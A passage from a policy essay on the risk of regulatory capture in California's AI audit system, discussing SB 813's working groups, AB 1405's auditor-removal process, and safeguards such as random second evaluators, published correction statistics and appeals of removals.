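AI may be more vulnerable to capture because few people understand the technology well. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The state needs their knowledge, but some of them will help write criteria for the auditors who later examine their employers. Evaluators could also capture an accreditor, for example by persuading it to set requirements that only established firms could meet. Politicians might also press a regulator to be lenient with companies they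 want to win an international race.

Choosing the second evaluator at random would make it harder for a captured accreditor to arrange a convenient finding. Publishing whether each correction made a model look safer or more dangerous would make bias easier to notice. Suppose that over several years an accreditor upheld 18 of 20 complaints that would make a model look safer, but only 4 of 20 that would make one look more dangerous. The first group of complaints may have been stronger, but outsiders would have good reason to ask for the samples and check them.

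Limiting the accreditor's powers would also limit what anyone could gain by capturing it. An accreditor that could only publish checked facts could do less damage if captured than one that could close an evaluator down, but it could not stop a bad evaluator from working. AB 1405 takes a middle course by letting the state remove an auditor only after the auditor has had a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. In such a small field, wrongly removing one evaluator could be as harmful as keeping a bad one, so evaluators should also be able to appeal a removal to someone outside the accreditor.
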